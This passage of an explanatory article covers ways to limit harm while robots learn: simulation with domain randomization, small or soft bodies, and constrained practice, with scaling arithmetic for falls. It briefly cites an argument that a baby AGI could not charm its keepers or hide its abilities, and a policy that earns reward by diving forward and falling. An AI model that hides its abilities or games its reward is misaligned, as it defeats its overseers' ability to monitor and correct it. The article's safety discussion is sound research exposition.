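# Training robots where unsafe actions do little harm: simulated, small and soft bodies, and guarded practice

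## What makes a robot's mistakes costly while it learns

In robot learning, a machine acquires a skill from data or from its own attempts instead of following rules that an engineer wrote in advance. Much of it relies on reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward. Some of the method's best-known successes came in games such as backgammon and Go, where losing does no damage. A physical robot that learns this way falls over, wears out its gears and may hit nearby objects or people. How much this matters depends largely on the robot's body. A robot that weighs about a kilogram can safely thrash around on a laboratory floor for an hour, but a heavy industrial arm moving the same way would be dangerous. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let robots make their early mistakes without doing much harm.

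### Learning to walk by trial and error

In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) taught a Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, to walk across a flat floor without any practice in simulation. The robot read its motor angles and the tilt of its body fifty times a second, and a neural network turned those readings and a short history of earlier ones into a target position for each leg. That network was the robot's policy, the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next.

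A motion-capture system tracked the robot's position, and a computer used it to calculate the reward for each step. The reward went up with distance covered and down with jerky joint movement. It also went down when the body rolled to one side or the front legs folded underneath, because those were the common ways of failing. The team didn't show the robot a gait, so the network had to find movements that raised the reward.

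The Minitaur robot practised in episodes, single tries that lasted at most ten seconds and ended early if it fell. A reset then returned the robot to a starting position. A person had to do this by hand when the robot had fallen or run out of floor. Meanwhile, another computer kept adjusting the network to make actions with better results more likely. After about 400 episodes over two hours, the robot walked at 0.32 metres per second, a little under one body length per second.

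The trouble comes at the beginning of those two hours, because the network started with random numbers and its first commands had nothing to do with walking. A learner that has not yet tried any action has no basis for preferring one to another, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not know. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) had their 1.2 kg four-legged robot make about four minutes of purely random movements before one of their two learning algorithms adjusted anything. The software's default was two and a half times as long, and they shortened it partly because random actions can damage the robot. Progress is slow even after adjustment begins. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) found that a Minitaur usually needed 10 to 20 episodes before it moved even a centimetre in the right direction.

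The designer also can't switch off exploration as soon as something works. In simulated tests, Haarnoja and colleagues found that the robot could gain some distance by diving forward and falling. A learner that only repeated its best result so far could get stuck doing this. Their algorithm avoids the problem by rewarding unpredictability as well as distance. The policy therefore keeps varying its movements, which eventually leads it to a better gait but also causes many of the falls.

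### Why a robot cannot simply start again

A simulator is a program that computes how a robot's body and surroundings would move. Resetting it means restoring some stored numbers, which takes no noticeable time, whereas a reset on hardware means moving a real object. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) pointed out in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* that the best algorithms of the day required the robot and its surroundings to return to an initial state after every episode.

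When a walking robot falls during training, resetting it takes time and human work. Ha and colleagues measured more than 12 seconds for each reset, longer than the attempt before it, and counted hundreds of human interventions in a single training run of Haarnoja and colleagues' 2018 system. That system used 160,000 control steps, which at fifty a second come to about 53 minutes of movement, so the robot was not walking for more than half of the two hours of training.

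Some tasks reduce the need for people to step in during training. Lupu and colleagues had their robot walk back and forth inside a circle so that nobody had to carry it back to the start, although it still got tangled in its own cables. They decided against a humanoid version, which would have needed someone to intervene repeatedly.

Unlike restarting a program, resetting a physical robot also never quite restores the original state. Brendan Tidd, a roboticist at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, told Radcliffe and Green (2026) that each attempt alters the starting conditions for the next. The Open Ant's feet, for example, wore into holes as it practised, and its steps ground a wooden floor into fine dust that changed the friction underfoot. Tidd also said that one minute of data takes one minute to collect.

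### Harm to the robot, to objects and to people

A robot's mistakes most often damage the robot itself, and falls are the obvious cause. How much damage a fall does depends heavily on the robot's build. *First do not fall* (2022) notes that robots with four or six legs can tolerate falls while learning because they get up easily, and contrasts them with humanoids. But a humanoid can also be built to withstand falls. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports 38 falls of a deliberately light two-legged robot, some onto concrete, with only two hardware failures, which it attributes to loose screws and glue. That record may not hold for larger robots. *SafeFall* (2025) treats falls of full-scale humanoids as serious enough to need a separate policy, which takes over once a fall is inevitable and tries to limit the damage.

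Wear and heat do less noticeable harm, which builds up over many steps. During the Open Ant's development, a hip cover fractured, leg housings cracked from accumulated stress and plastic gears wore down. A cheaper version of the robot had motors too weak for its weight, which repeatedly triggered overheating warnings. When Lupu and colleagues loaded that version until its joints stalled, one knee motor reached its 72°C limit and shut down after about half an hour.

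Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) observed in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* that a robot arm that applies too much torque (turning force at a joint) may break the object it is handling or something nearby. Tasks such as polishing, cutting or fitting a peg into a hole increase this risk because the robot has to press on something to do them. A sharp knock or steady excess pressure can ruin the workpiece or injure a person who shares the workspace.

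A robot can harm people while it is learning or afterwards, and the remedies differ. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, call safety during learning "safe exploration" and safety when the finished policy is at work "safe execution". During learning, a laboratory can put the robot in an isolated space with nothing important in it. This protects people until the robot leaves, but, as Held and colleagues noted, a robot meant to work around people will then have trained without them and may behave unexpectedly near them. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, cite reports that industrial injuries rose after the introduction of AI-controlled robots. Those robots were already at work, so the reports are evidence about deployment, not training.

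The line between the two phases blurs when a robot goes on learning in its workplace. Many methods penalise unsafe behaviour during training and promise a safe policy at the end. Held and colleagues objected that this leaves out everything the robot does on the way there, and they proposed keeping expected damage below a limit at every stage of learning. Suppose that damage can happen only when the robot does something unsafe. Let *p* be the probability that it does, and *D* the worst damage that could follow. Then

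expected damage ≤ *p* × *D*.

A beginner has a high *p* almost by definition, so it can stay within the limit only if *D* is small. As *p* falls with practice, the designer can let *D* grow.

### What counts as a low-stakes setting

Two robots can have the same expected damage but pose different risks while they learn. A robot that makes an unsafe move in a tenth of its tries, doing one unit of damage each time, averages 0.1 units per try. So does a robot that makes an unsafe move once in a thousand tries but does a hundred units of damage. The first will have plenty of small mishaps to learn from, while the second may do severe damage before it has learned anything.

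These cases differ in whether the stakes are low. In *Low Stakes Alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) called a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. He was writing about AI systems in general. For a robot, this means a setting is low-stakes if a few mistakes can't cause serious or lasting harm.

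Christiano also gave a formal version with two quantities: ρ, the most harm a single decision can do, and *k*, the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from the latest data. Their product is the most damage the system can do in that time, and the stakes are low when it is small compared with the total value at issue. His target is for the learner to fall short of a well-behaved one, over *T* decisions, by an amount proportional to ρ*k*√*T*. A hundred times as many decisions would then bring only ten times the total shortfall, so the average shortfall per decision would shrink. He argued that such a bound is plausible for neural networks but did not prove it.

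Retraining a robot faster lowers *k*, but this helps little when ρ is large, because one swing of a heavy arm can do serious harm. The definition describes the setting more than the learner, so the same clumsy policy may be low-stakes in a one-kilogram robot and dangerous in a hundred-kilogram one.

Low-stakes mistakes can still do harm. Christiano warned that a situation can deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces if nobody understands what is going on, and gear wear is a simple example. Retraining corrects only what the reward measures, and the Open Ant's reward measured only progress across the floor. A gait that ground down the feet therefore scored as well as a gentle one, at least until the damage slowed the robot.

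### The safe exploration problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines safe exploration as making sure that a learner's exploratory actions do not have bad or irreversible consequences that outweigh what it gains by exploring. For example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Later work on robot safety, including that of Held and colleagues, took up this account of the problem.

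Common exploration methods don't distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. Some occasionally pick an action at random, while others treat untried actions as promising until the robot has tried them. Amodei and colleagues added that a more sophisticated method might be worse, since consistently following a bad plan can do more harm than scattered random moves. Engineers often get by with a fixed override, such as a rule that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, but it becomes less practical as the robot's surroundings get more complicated.

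"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists six ways to make exploration safer. A designer can change what the learner optimises so that rare disasters count for more than they would in a plain average. The learner can start from a reasonable policy based on expert demonstrations and stray only a little from it. It can explore in simulation, although the paper says some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary because no simulator captures complex situations perfectly. It can explore freely where even the worst action does limited or recoverable harm, as when a quadcopter flies high enough for a person or another policy to rescue it. A trusted policy can oversee the learner and, for example, let an aircraft dive only if it could pull out in time. Finally, a human can approve risky actions, but this fails when there are too many or they come too fast to judge.

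The list still holds up well a decade later, and the problem remains. Zhang and colleagues still described safety, during both exploration and execution, as a critical bottleneck for robots that work in contact with things.

### Three answers and what divides them

Most work on limiting the harm from physical robots' early mistakes has focused on three approaches, which differ in how they affect the product *p* × *D*.

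One approach is to let the robot fail in a simulator, often while varying the simulator's physical settings (domain randomization), so that *D* is zero until the finished policy moves to a real machine. Another is to keep *D* low by giving the robot a small, soft or weak body to learn in, as children have. Softness here means compliance, how far a body or joint gives way when pushed. Software can provide some compliance. For example, Haarnoja and colleagues set their Minitaur's motors to correct position errors only gently, for safety. A third approach keeps the full-strength robot but limits what it can do while it practises, for instance through constrained learning, in which the robot seeks reward subject to a limit on unsafe behaviour.

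Supporters of these methods disagree on four questions of fact. The first is how much time and breakage learning on hardware involves. If it involves little of either, there is less reason to leave the real robot. Second, the case for simulation depends on how well simulated skill works on the real robot, and therefore on the size of the reality gap, the difference between how a simulated robot and its physical counterpart behave. Third, the case for a weak body depends on whether skill carries over to a strong one, which moves and strikes differently. The fourth question is whether a robot whose errors have done almost no harm learns to avoid those that would do serious harm later, when *D* is no longer small. This matters for any method that makes mistakes less harmful.

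## Learning in simulation first

When a simulated robot falls, the learner loses some reward and the next attempt starts at once. Nothing breaks, so *D* stays at zero until the finished policy runs on a real machine. People who favour simulation expect *p*, the probability of an unsafe action, to be low by then, because the robot will have made its early mistakes in simulation.

Learning also takes a lot of practice. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a review of work on two-legged walking, learning a stable gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions, which would mean months of continuous operation on hardware. Months seems high for the movement alone, since 50 million interactions at 50 a second take less than twelve days, but a real robot also loses time to resets and repairs, and some policies have needed several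 times as many interactions.

A simulator speeds up practice by running many copies of the robot at once, all training the same policy. If 4,096 copies run at real-time speed, they gather 4,096 robot-hours of experience every hour, or about 171 days of non-stop practice. Gathering that much in an hour on hardware would take 4,096 robots and many people to pick them up when they fall.

The program can also return a robot to any state it has stored, including ones that nobody could set up by hand. Bohlinger and Peters (2026) do this in *XMimic and XSoma* while training a simulated humanoid to copy recorded human movements. Their software regularly tests the policy, finds the moments when it fails, and starts some of the next attempts just before them. A simulated fall still leads only to the penalty the designers chose, unless the simulator also records damage.

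### From the simulator to the robot

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) applied the whole method to ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. Each of its twelve joints has a spring between the motor and the leg, which helps the robot survive impacts but makes it hard to simulate.

The team first modeled the robot's body, taking the masses and shapes of the parts from design drawings. They expected errors of up to about 20 percent because the drawings left out cables and electronics.

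Hwangbo and colleagues next had to measure what they couldn't get from the drawings, chiefly how the motors behaved. Software delays, the motor's own controller and the give of the spring all affect how the leg responds to a command. An earlier attempt to capture all this in equations had needed nearly a hundred parameters. They instead recorded the robot moving its feet up and down at varying speeds while someone disturbed it by hand. Less than four minutes of recording gave them over a million readings, because they could pool the data from twelve identical motors. They used these readings to train a small neural network to predict a joint's torque from its recent speeds and position errors. On readings held back for checking, the network was off by 0.74 newton-metres on average, compared with 3.55 for a model that assumed instant, perfect motors.

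With both models in place, the team trained the policy by reinforcement learning. The simulation ran about a thousand times faster than real time on one desktop computer, and no training session lasted more than eleven hours. The team trained on thirty simulated versions of ANYmal, with the masses of the parts varied by up to 15 percent and the centres of mass moved by up to two centimetres. They then copied the finished network onto the real robot, which reached 1.5 metres per second, compared with 1.58 in simulation and a previous record of 1.2 for the same machine. A separate policy learned to get up after a fall and succeeded from all nine positions the team placed the robot in, including one almost upside down.

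To test how much the motor model mattered, Hwangbo and colleagues repeated the training with the perfect-motor model, and again with one built from equations that they had spent more than a week tuning. With both policies, the real robot shook its legs violently and fell before completing one step. The rest of the training was identical, so varying the robot's masses hadn't made up for the inaccurate motor models, whereas four minutes of measurement had been enough to fix the problem. Simpler machines may need less measurement, as Hwangbo and colleagues noted that equations had been accurate enough to transfer walking to the Minitaur, whose motors drive its legs directly.

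After the transfer, some policies use a memory to adjust as they run, and engineers can also change the simulator and retrain after watching the real robot. ANYmal needed little adaptation. Its policy for getting up worked on the first attempt on hardware, and the team raised the success rate to 100 percent by relaxing a limit on joint speed.

### Domain randomization and its price

Domain randomization is the usual way to deal with the error that measurement always leaves. In an early demonstration, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) varied a simulator's physics while a robot arm learned to push an object to a target (*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*). The policy then worked on a real arm without further training.

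At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new values for settings such as mass, friction and delay. Let ξ stand for one complete set of values and *q* for the distribution they come from. With the notation slightly simplified, *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023) gives the goal as finding the policy π that maximizes

E[ *R*(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from *q*, where *R*(π, ξ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ].

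Here *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) is the reward for taking action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ at step *t*, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. *R* is a policy's expected total reward on one simulated robot, and the outer E averages it over all the simulated robots. The policy with the best average may not be the best for any particular robot, including the real one.

Suppose that a fast gait earns 10 points on a floor with good grip and nothing on a slippery one, while a careful gait earns 6 on either. A robot that trains only on floors with good grip will learn the fast gait. If half of the simulated floors are slippery, the fast gait averages 5 points and the careful gait 6, so the robot will learn the careful one. It can then cope with slippery floors, but on a floor with good grip it earns 4 points fewer than the fast gait would, because it walks carefully there too.

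A distribution that is too narrow can be worse than one that is too wide. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three widths for a humanoid that follows speed commands. The typical error in forward speed was 0.20 metres per second with the middle width, 0.27 with the wide one and 0.35 with the narrow one, while sideways movement and turning hardly changed. The researchers had tuned the middle width for this robot, so its lower error isn't surprising, and the difference between the other two is more informative.

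Theory gives some support to randomization but also shows why its range matters. Chen, Hu and Jin (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved that it can succeed under mild conditions without any data from the real robot. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) points out, however, that their bound on the policy's shortfall grows as *N*³ log *N*, where *N* is the number of candidate simulators. Doubling *N* therefore makes the bound more than eight times as large, which weakens the guarantee.

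*Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) also shows that, with many settings, a uniform random draw almost never lands close to the real robot. If each of ten settings has a one-in-five chance of being about right, all ten will be right about once in ten million draws. In practice the match may not have to be that good, since Peng and colleagues' policies could handle physics well outside what they had trained on. Still, it makes sense to use knowledge of the real machine to decide where to randomize. One method fits the distribution of settings to recordings from the robot before training starts. For tasks that need speed or precision, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) similarly recommends measuring the important properties as accurately as practical, then randomizing around the remaining uncertainty.

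Memory can also reduce the performance lost by training on a wide distribution, and it is important in Chen and colleagues' theory. In the two-floor example, a policy that could recognise a slippery floor from its first few steps could then choose the right gait. It would average close to 8 points, more than either gait alone.

### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI tried these ideas on the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which is much harder to simulate because it has five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained the hand to turn a block in its palm to a series of requested orientations. The learner earned reward for bringing the block closer to the target, with a bonus of 5 for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block.

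The simulator was only a rough copy of the hand. For example, it applied torque directly to the joints, while the real hand moves them by pulling on tendons. The team therefore randomized nearly everything. They varied the masses of the block and the hand's parts by up to 50 percent and friction by up to 30 percent, and they added delays, noise and small random forces. Randomization increased the simulated experience the policy needed from about 3 years to about 100, and the training time from an hour and a half to 50 hours on a cluster of 384 machines and 8 graphics processors (GPUs).

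On the real hand, the fully randomized policy achieved a median of 13 rotations in a row over ten trials, while a policy trained in the plain simulator achieved a median of zero. The team alternated between policies during testing in case the hand's condition changed, so wear is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The randomized policy's results ranged from one rotation to 50, the most the test allowed, and its median in simulation was 50.

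Memory also helped. A version without it, trained with the same randomization, had a median of 3.5 rotations. After five seconds of simulated handling, researchers could predict from the network's memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80 percent of cases. The network had not been trained to estimate the block's size, so it apparently learned to do so because this helped with the task.

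A year later, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) used the same type of hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the hand had to carry them out. Choosing the ranges for simulated properties manually had taken months in the earlier project, so the team automated it. Training started in a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real hand. From time to time the program set one property to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. It widened the range if the policy did well enough and narrowed it if the policy did badly.

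Training ran for several months on 64 GPUs and 920 other machines, and the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. It was tested on a fixed scramble that required 43 successful operations. The best policy completed the scramble in two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six. It relied on sensors inside the cube to tell how far each face had turned. When it had to judge this from cameras, it never completed the scramble.

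A policy with manually chosen ranges never got halfway, but it had much less training than the best policy, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wider ranges. The team ran a fairer comparison on the original block task, giving two policies equal training time. On the real hand, the policy with automatic ranges had a median of 11.5 rotations and the one with manual ranges had a median of 1, even though the manual-range policy had scored slightly higher in simulation.

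In these experiments, more variation kept improving the result on the real hand, despite the warning about wide ranges. The policies had memory and could adjust to the hand they were controlling, so they had less need for a single cautious strategy. Their training also started with narrow ranges. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies on wide ranges from the beginning, wider ranges slowed learning, and they suspected that learning would fail altogether on hard enough tasks.

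### Training times fall to minutes

Very few laboratories could afford months on a cluster. Two years later, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues needed under 20 minutes on a single workstation GPU to train ANYmal to cross rough ground and stairs (*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Comparable policies had taken 12 to 120 hours to train. Training ANYmal to walk on flat ground took less than four minutes.

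Rudin and colleagues got most of the gain by running both the simulation and the learning on the GPU. Earlier systems usually simulated the robots on ordinary processors and then sent the data to a GPU for learning, and the transfer was a bottleneck. Rudin and colleagues' system trained 4,096 simulated robots side by side. Each robot took 24 steps, about half a second of movement, before the program updated the shared policy, and the program made 1,500 such updates. Each robot therefore practised for only 12 simulated minutes, but together they gathered about 819 hours of practice, or 34 days. That is some 147 million steps, about 900 times as many as Haarnoja and colleagues' Minitaur took to learn on a real floor, although the Minitaur had a much easier task.

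Adding copies helps only up to a point, because with too many, each one moves so briefly between updates that the algorithm can't connect actions with their results. The team also found that the robots had to begin on easy ground. A robot that walked off the edge of its patch moved to a harder one at the next reset, where the steps might be 20 centimetres high instead of 5. A robot that covered less than half the required distance moved to an easier one.

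Training was harder to speed up for humanoids because they have more joints to coordinate, and the randomization needed for reliable transfer to real robots had pushed training time back up to several hours. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, cut this to 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Their algorithms reuse old experience instead of discarding it after each update, and their reward has fewer than ten terms, while others often have more than twenty. The simulated robots learned to walk on rough ground with random masses, friction and delays, while being shoved regularly. The team ran policies trained this way on two physical humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. Another policy, trained with more computing power, enabled the G1 to perform a dance lasting more than two minutes.

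By 2026 Bohlinger and Peters had cut the training time for a similar walking task to 46 seconds on four data-centre GPUs, excluding start-up, which adds between 20 seconds and about 3 minutes. On one GPU their method took two and a half minutes, still 3.8 times faster than Seo and colleagues' algorithm on the same type of chip. They have tested their policies only in simulation and leave tests on a real G1 to future work, so their result is evidence about computing speed but provides little evidence about transfer to a real robot.

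### Simulators that learn from data

Bohlinger and Peters speed up training partly by having the policy do most of its practice in a world model instead of a physics simulator. The world model is a neural network trained to predict the robot's next state from its current state and action. It runs about 65 times faster than the physics simulator that supplies its training data. For walking, the world model predicts only how the robot moves, while ordinary code calculates the rewards and the height of the ground under the feet.

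This world model learned from a conventional simulator, so any mistakes in that simulator's physics can carry over to it. Other groups train world models on video of real robots. These models take the current camera images and an action, and generate the images that should follow. A policy can keep responding to the generated images with new actions without moving anything real. Nobody has to write equations for the objects in the scene, which is the hard part of simulating many household and factory tasks.

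*World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes two main uses for world models in policy learning. A policy can practise inside one by reinforcement learning, or a working robot can use one to predict the results of several possible actions before choosing between them. *WoVR+* (2026) applies the first idea to a policy that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The experiments test whether the policy can improve through practice in a world model alone, and include tests on real robots and tasks that combine several skills in sequence.

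World models may also save work in testing. A policy meant for many tasks in many places needs a huge number of trials, and each real one takes staff time and wears the hardware. *RoboWorld* (2026) trains a video model on many real recordings and runs eight publicly available policies inside it to see whether the results agree with tests on physical robots. According to *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), another survey, predicted success rates don't always match real ones but can still help engineers rank policies.

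A world model is least reliable in situations that its data doesn't cover. Bohlinger and Peters ran into this problem when every simulated robot added random noise to its actions to explore. The data then contained no examples of the policy acting without noise, as it would after training. After about 45 minutes of training, the noise-free policy sank into a crouch and fell in up to 61 percent of test episodes. They solved the problem by having half of the robots act without noise, which takes almost no effort in a simulator. With a model trained on real recordings, filling a gap means collecting more real data, and people have most reason to avoid collecting data on crashes.

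### What the method still needs from the real robot

The physical robot is still needed for measurement, tuning and final testing. The measurements can be quick, as with ANYmal's four minutes of motor data, but they may not stay valid. When Akkaya and colleagues ran OpenAI's 2018 policy again in 2019, its median fell from 13 rotations to 2, which they attributed to changes in the hand and the simulation since then. ANYmal's policies lasted better, working through more than three months of heavy use, during which the team added about two kilograms of equipment and fitted one joint with a drive whose spring was three times stiffer. The difference may be that walking tolerates more error than turning a small block with robotic fingers.

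Tuning is necessary because some faults appear only on hardware. *HuMBLE* (2026) reports that a Unitree G1 moved with excessively stiff ankles when researchers first ran their final policy on it. They added uneven ground to the simulation so that the policy would practise with a wider range of ankle angles, but only in the second half of training, to avoid spoiling the style of the movements. Seo and colleagues say this is the normal pattern in the field, where researchers train a policy, run it on the robot, correct the simulator for whatever went wrong and train again until the policy is reliable.

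Their answer is to make training fast. If it takes 15 minutes, an engineer can repeat this cycle many times in a day. Hwangbo and colleagues made a similar argument about the reward, which took them about two days to design for walking and about a week for getting up. They did all of this tuning in simulation, so they expected it to go faster as computers improved. Getting up took longer largely because of safety, since it was hard to design a reward that taught the robot to avoid heavy impacts and not hit its own fragile parts.

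Faster computers shorten only the simulated part of the cycle, which was already safe. Each round still ends with an untested policy on a full-strength robot, where *D* is no longer zero, and a mismatch with the simulation can cause motion as violent as ANYmal's when its motors were badly modelled. These trials can do damage even if, as supporters can argue, the robot arrives with most of its skill and needs only a few. The OpenAI hand did no learning on hardware, yet Andrychowicz and colleagues counted breakages among the main difficulties of their project, and repairs often changed the hand slightly between tests.

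Teams often restrict the real robot as well. Rudin and colleagues limited ANYmal to 0.6 metres per second on hardware because its map of the ground was less accurate than the simulated one, which caused trouble mainly at high speed. For the Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues set the torque limit of each motor in the hand by trial, choosing the lowest value at which the fingers still reliably reached their commanded positions.

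## Learning in a small, soft or weak body

A policy trained in a simulator still makes its first real movements in a full-strength machine. A robot can instead learn on hardware from the start if its body is too small, soft or weak for a mistake to do much damage. Such a body keeps *D* low however often the robot makes mistakes.

In 1950, before robot learning began, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested building a machine with a childlike mind and educating it, instead of programming in everything an adult knows. In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) applied his idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can handle situations its designers did not foresee. They argued that any such system would have to start in a relatively harmless, baby-like state. Its developers could then teach it, watch what it learned and let it develop only as far as they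 were comfortable with.

Turing, like Bieger and colleagues, was concerned with the mind. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, extended the idea to the body. According to Futurism, she told *Wired* around the end of 2019 that researchers needed a "little, helpless, not-very-strong robot that can't break things very much". Somebody else would look after the robot, and it would later become a system that could go out into the world.

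Gopnik's reasons had as much to do with learning as with safety. She thought a robot taught step by step, or rewarded for reaching one goal, might learn only one way to do one task. A robot that can play safely can try things that look pointless and may become more adaptable as a result. Her proposal depends on a carer as well as a weak body, and it assumes that the robot's skills will still work in a stronger body.

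### How infants fall

*How Do You Learn to Walk?* (Adolph, Cole and colleagues, 2012) found that children aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour during free play. Children who had just started walking fell about as often as experienced crawlers but went farther and faster, so switching to a less stable way of moving had little downside.

Most of these falls do no harm. *Walking and falling* (Ossmy, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that infants rarely cry after falling, go back to playing within two seconds and don't avoid the place where they fell. Falls injure only about 3 percent of infants, mainly when they fall from a height, such as down stairs or off a balcony. Infants are short, light and slow, so a fall releases about 18 times less energy than it would at adult size and walking speed. They also grab furniture, bend their knees and put out their hands, and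 they usually land on well-padded parts of the body.

Ossmy and colleagues then tested whether harmless falls help learning. They trained a simulated two-legged robot, 57 cm tall, on paths that real infants had taken around a playroom. In each training run they set the penalty for falling at one of five levels, from zero to 100 times the standard value. Over 12,500 runs, robots with lower penalties walked farther and better, and those with no penalty did best. The advantage was greater on paths the robot hadn't practised.

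This supports Gopnik's view that a learner benefits from not having to worry about mistakes. But the robot could walk slowly before training, and it learned by adjusting about 40 settings in an existing walking program, so the experiment tested how a robot improves a gait rather than how it discovers one. Also, a physical robot trained with no penalty would learn as freely only if its body could survive the falls.

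Hospital records make falls look more dangerous because they leave out children who fell and needed no treatment. *Mechanisms and Severity of Injuries in Infants and Children <2 Years* (2026) covers 30 years of cases at a European trauma centre and attributes 77.9 percent of the injuries to falls, although most injuries were minor. It cites earlier research which found that babies under one were most often hurt when a carer dropped them or tripped while carrying them, while older children most often fell off furniture. Being short protects children only when they fall from their own height, and a small robot likewise loses much of its protection when someone puts it on a workbench.

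Skill may protect infants from some injuries when they fall. *Head biomechanics of video recorded falls involving children in a childcare setting* compares falls at a childcare centre with experiments from the 1980s on the bodies of infants who had died. In those experiments, drops from 0.82 metres onto stone, carpet or linoleum fractured all 15 skulls. Children at the centre who fell at least that far and hit their heads had no fractures. They may have braced themselves, but their skulls may also have been stronger because they were older or because living bone behaves differently. If bracing explains part of the difference, a robot would need a similar skill to get the same protection.

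### Weakness and ignorance

Infants are also harmless because they know so little. A child with an adult's knowledge could do serious harm without being strong, for example by lighting a fire or persuading someone to open a locked door. One can therefore object that the comparison with infants attributes safety to their weak bodies when it comes from their ignorance.

Bieger and colleagues argue that their baby AGI is harmless because it has no experience and only the resources that its developers give it. They thought that it could not charm its keepers or hide its abilities, and that developers would notice if it started acquiring dangerous skills. Their argument doesn't require the system to be physically weak. Inexperience is not enough to make a robot safe, though, because an untrained heavy arm is dangerous from its first random command.

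The objection hardly applies to a policy that only turns joint readings into motor commands. Such a policy can hurt someone only by moving, so a weak body limits the harm whatever the policy has learned. The objection is stronger for a robot whose policy builds on a large model trained on text and video, which may have learned ways to cause harm that take little strength. Even a robot without such a model could start a fire by accident, since knocking over a candle takes almost no force. *D* therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the body, which is one reason Gopnik's robot needs a carer.

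A child's strength and judgement also grow together over many years. Engineers can copy a policy into a stronger robot in seconds, so they would have to decide when the policy was ready.

### How harm changes with size

Suppose that two robots have the same shape and materials, but one is *s* times as tall as the other. Its volume is *s*³ times as large, and so is its mass. When it topples, its centre of mass also drops *s* times as far. A fall releases energy *mgh*, where *m* is the mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the distance that the centre of mass drops. Therefore

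fall energy ∝ *s*³ × *s* = *s*⁴, and fall energy per kilogram ∝ *s*.

Shrinking a robot protects bystanders much more than it protects the robot. A robot half as tall falls with one-sixteenth of the energy, and a person underneath it is exposed to that total. Each kilogram of the robot's body, however, still has to absorb half as much energy as before.

The estimate for infants fits this rule fairly well. By the rule, a body that falls with one-eighteenth of an adult's energy would be just under half as tall, and a one-year-old is a little under half an adult's height. The match is only rough because infants have different proportions from adults and the estimate by Ossmy and colleagues also allowed for walking speed.

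Real robots aren't exactly the same shape either, but the effect is still large. *ToddlerBot* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a humanoid that is 0.56 metres tall and weighs 3.4 kg, and lists the Unitree G1 at 1.32 metres and 35 kg. The table compares the two robots' falls, assuming that each robot's centre of mass starts at half its height and drops freely to the floor.

| | ToddlerBot | Unitree G1 | Ratio |
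|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.56 m | 1.32 m | 2.4 |
| Mass | 3.4 kg | 35 kg | 10 |
| Fall energy | 9.3 J | 227 J | 24 |
| Fall energy per kilogram | 2.7 J | 6.5 J | 2.4 |
| Speed at the floor | 2.3 m/s | 3.6 m/s | 1.5 |

When ToddlerBot falls, it releases about as much energy as a one-kilogram bag of sugar dropped from just under a metre. A falling G1 releases about 24 times as much.

A smaller robot also needs less strength. When choosing motors, Shi and colleagues assumed that the torque a joint needs for a given movement is proportional to the robot's height times its weight. By that rule, ToddlerBot needs about one sixty-fourth of the joint torque of an average adult. Its arms are shorter, so the force at the hand shrinks less than the torque does. For robots of the same shape, this force grows with the cube of height, so a half-size robot can push about one-eighth as hard.

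### The force of a collision

The energy of a blow doesn't fully determine how much it hurts, because a cushion can absorb the same energy with less force. A simple model shows what the peak force depends on. Suppose that two bodies with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ collide at speed *v*. Treat everything that gives way between them, such as skin, padding or a springy joint, as a single spring of stiffness *k*. The spring must absorb the energy of the bodies' relative motion, which is ½μ*v*². Here μ is the reduced mass,

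μ = *m*₁*m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂).

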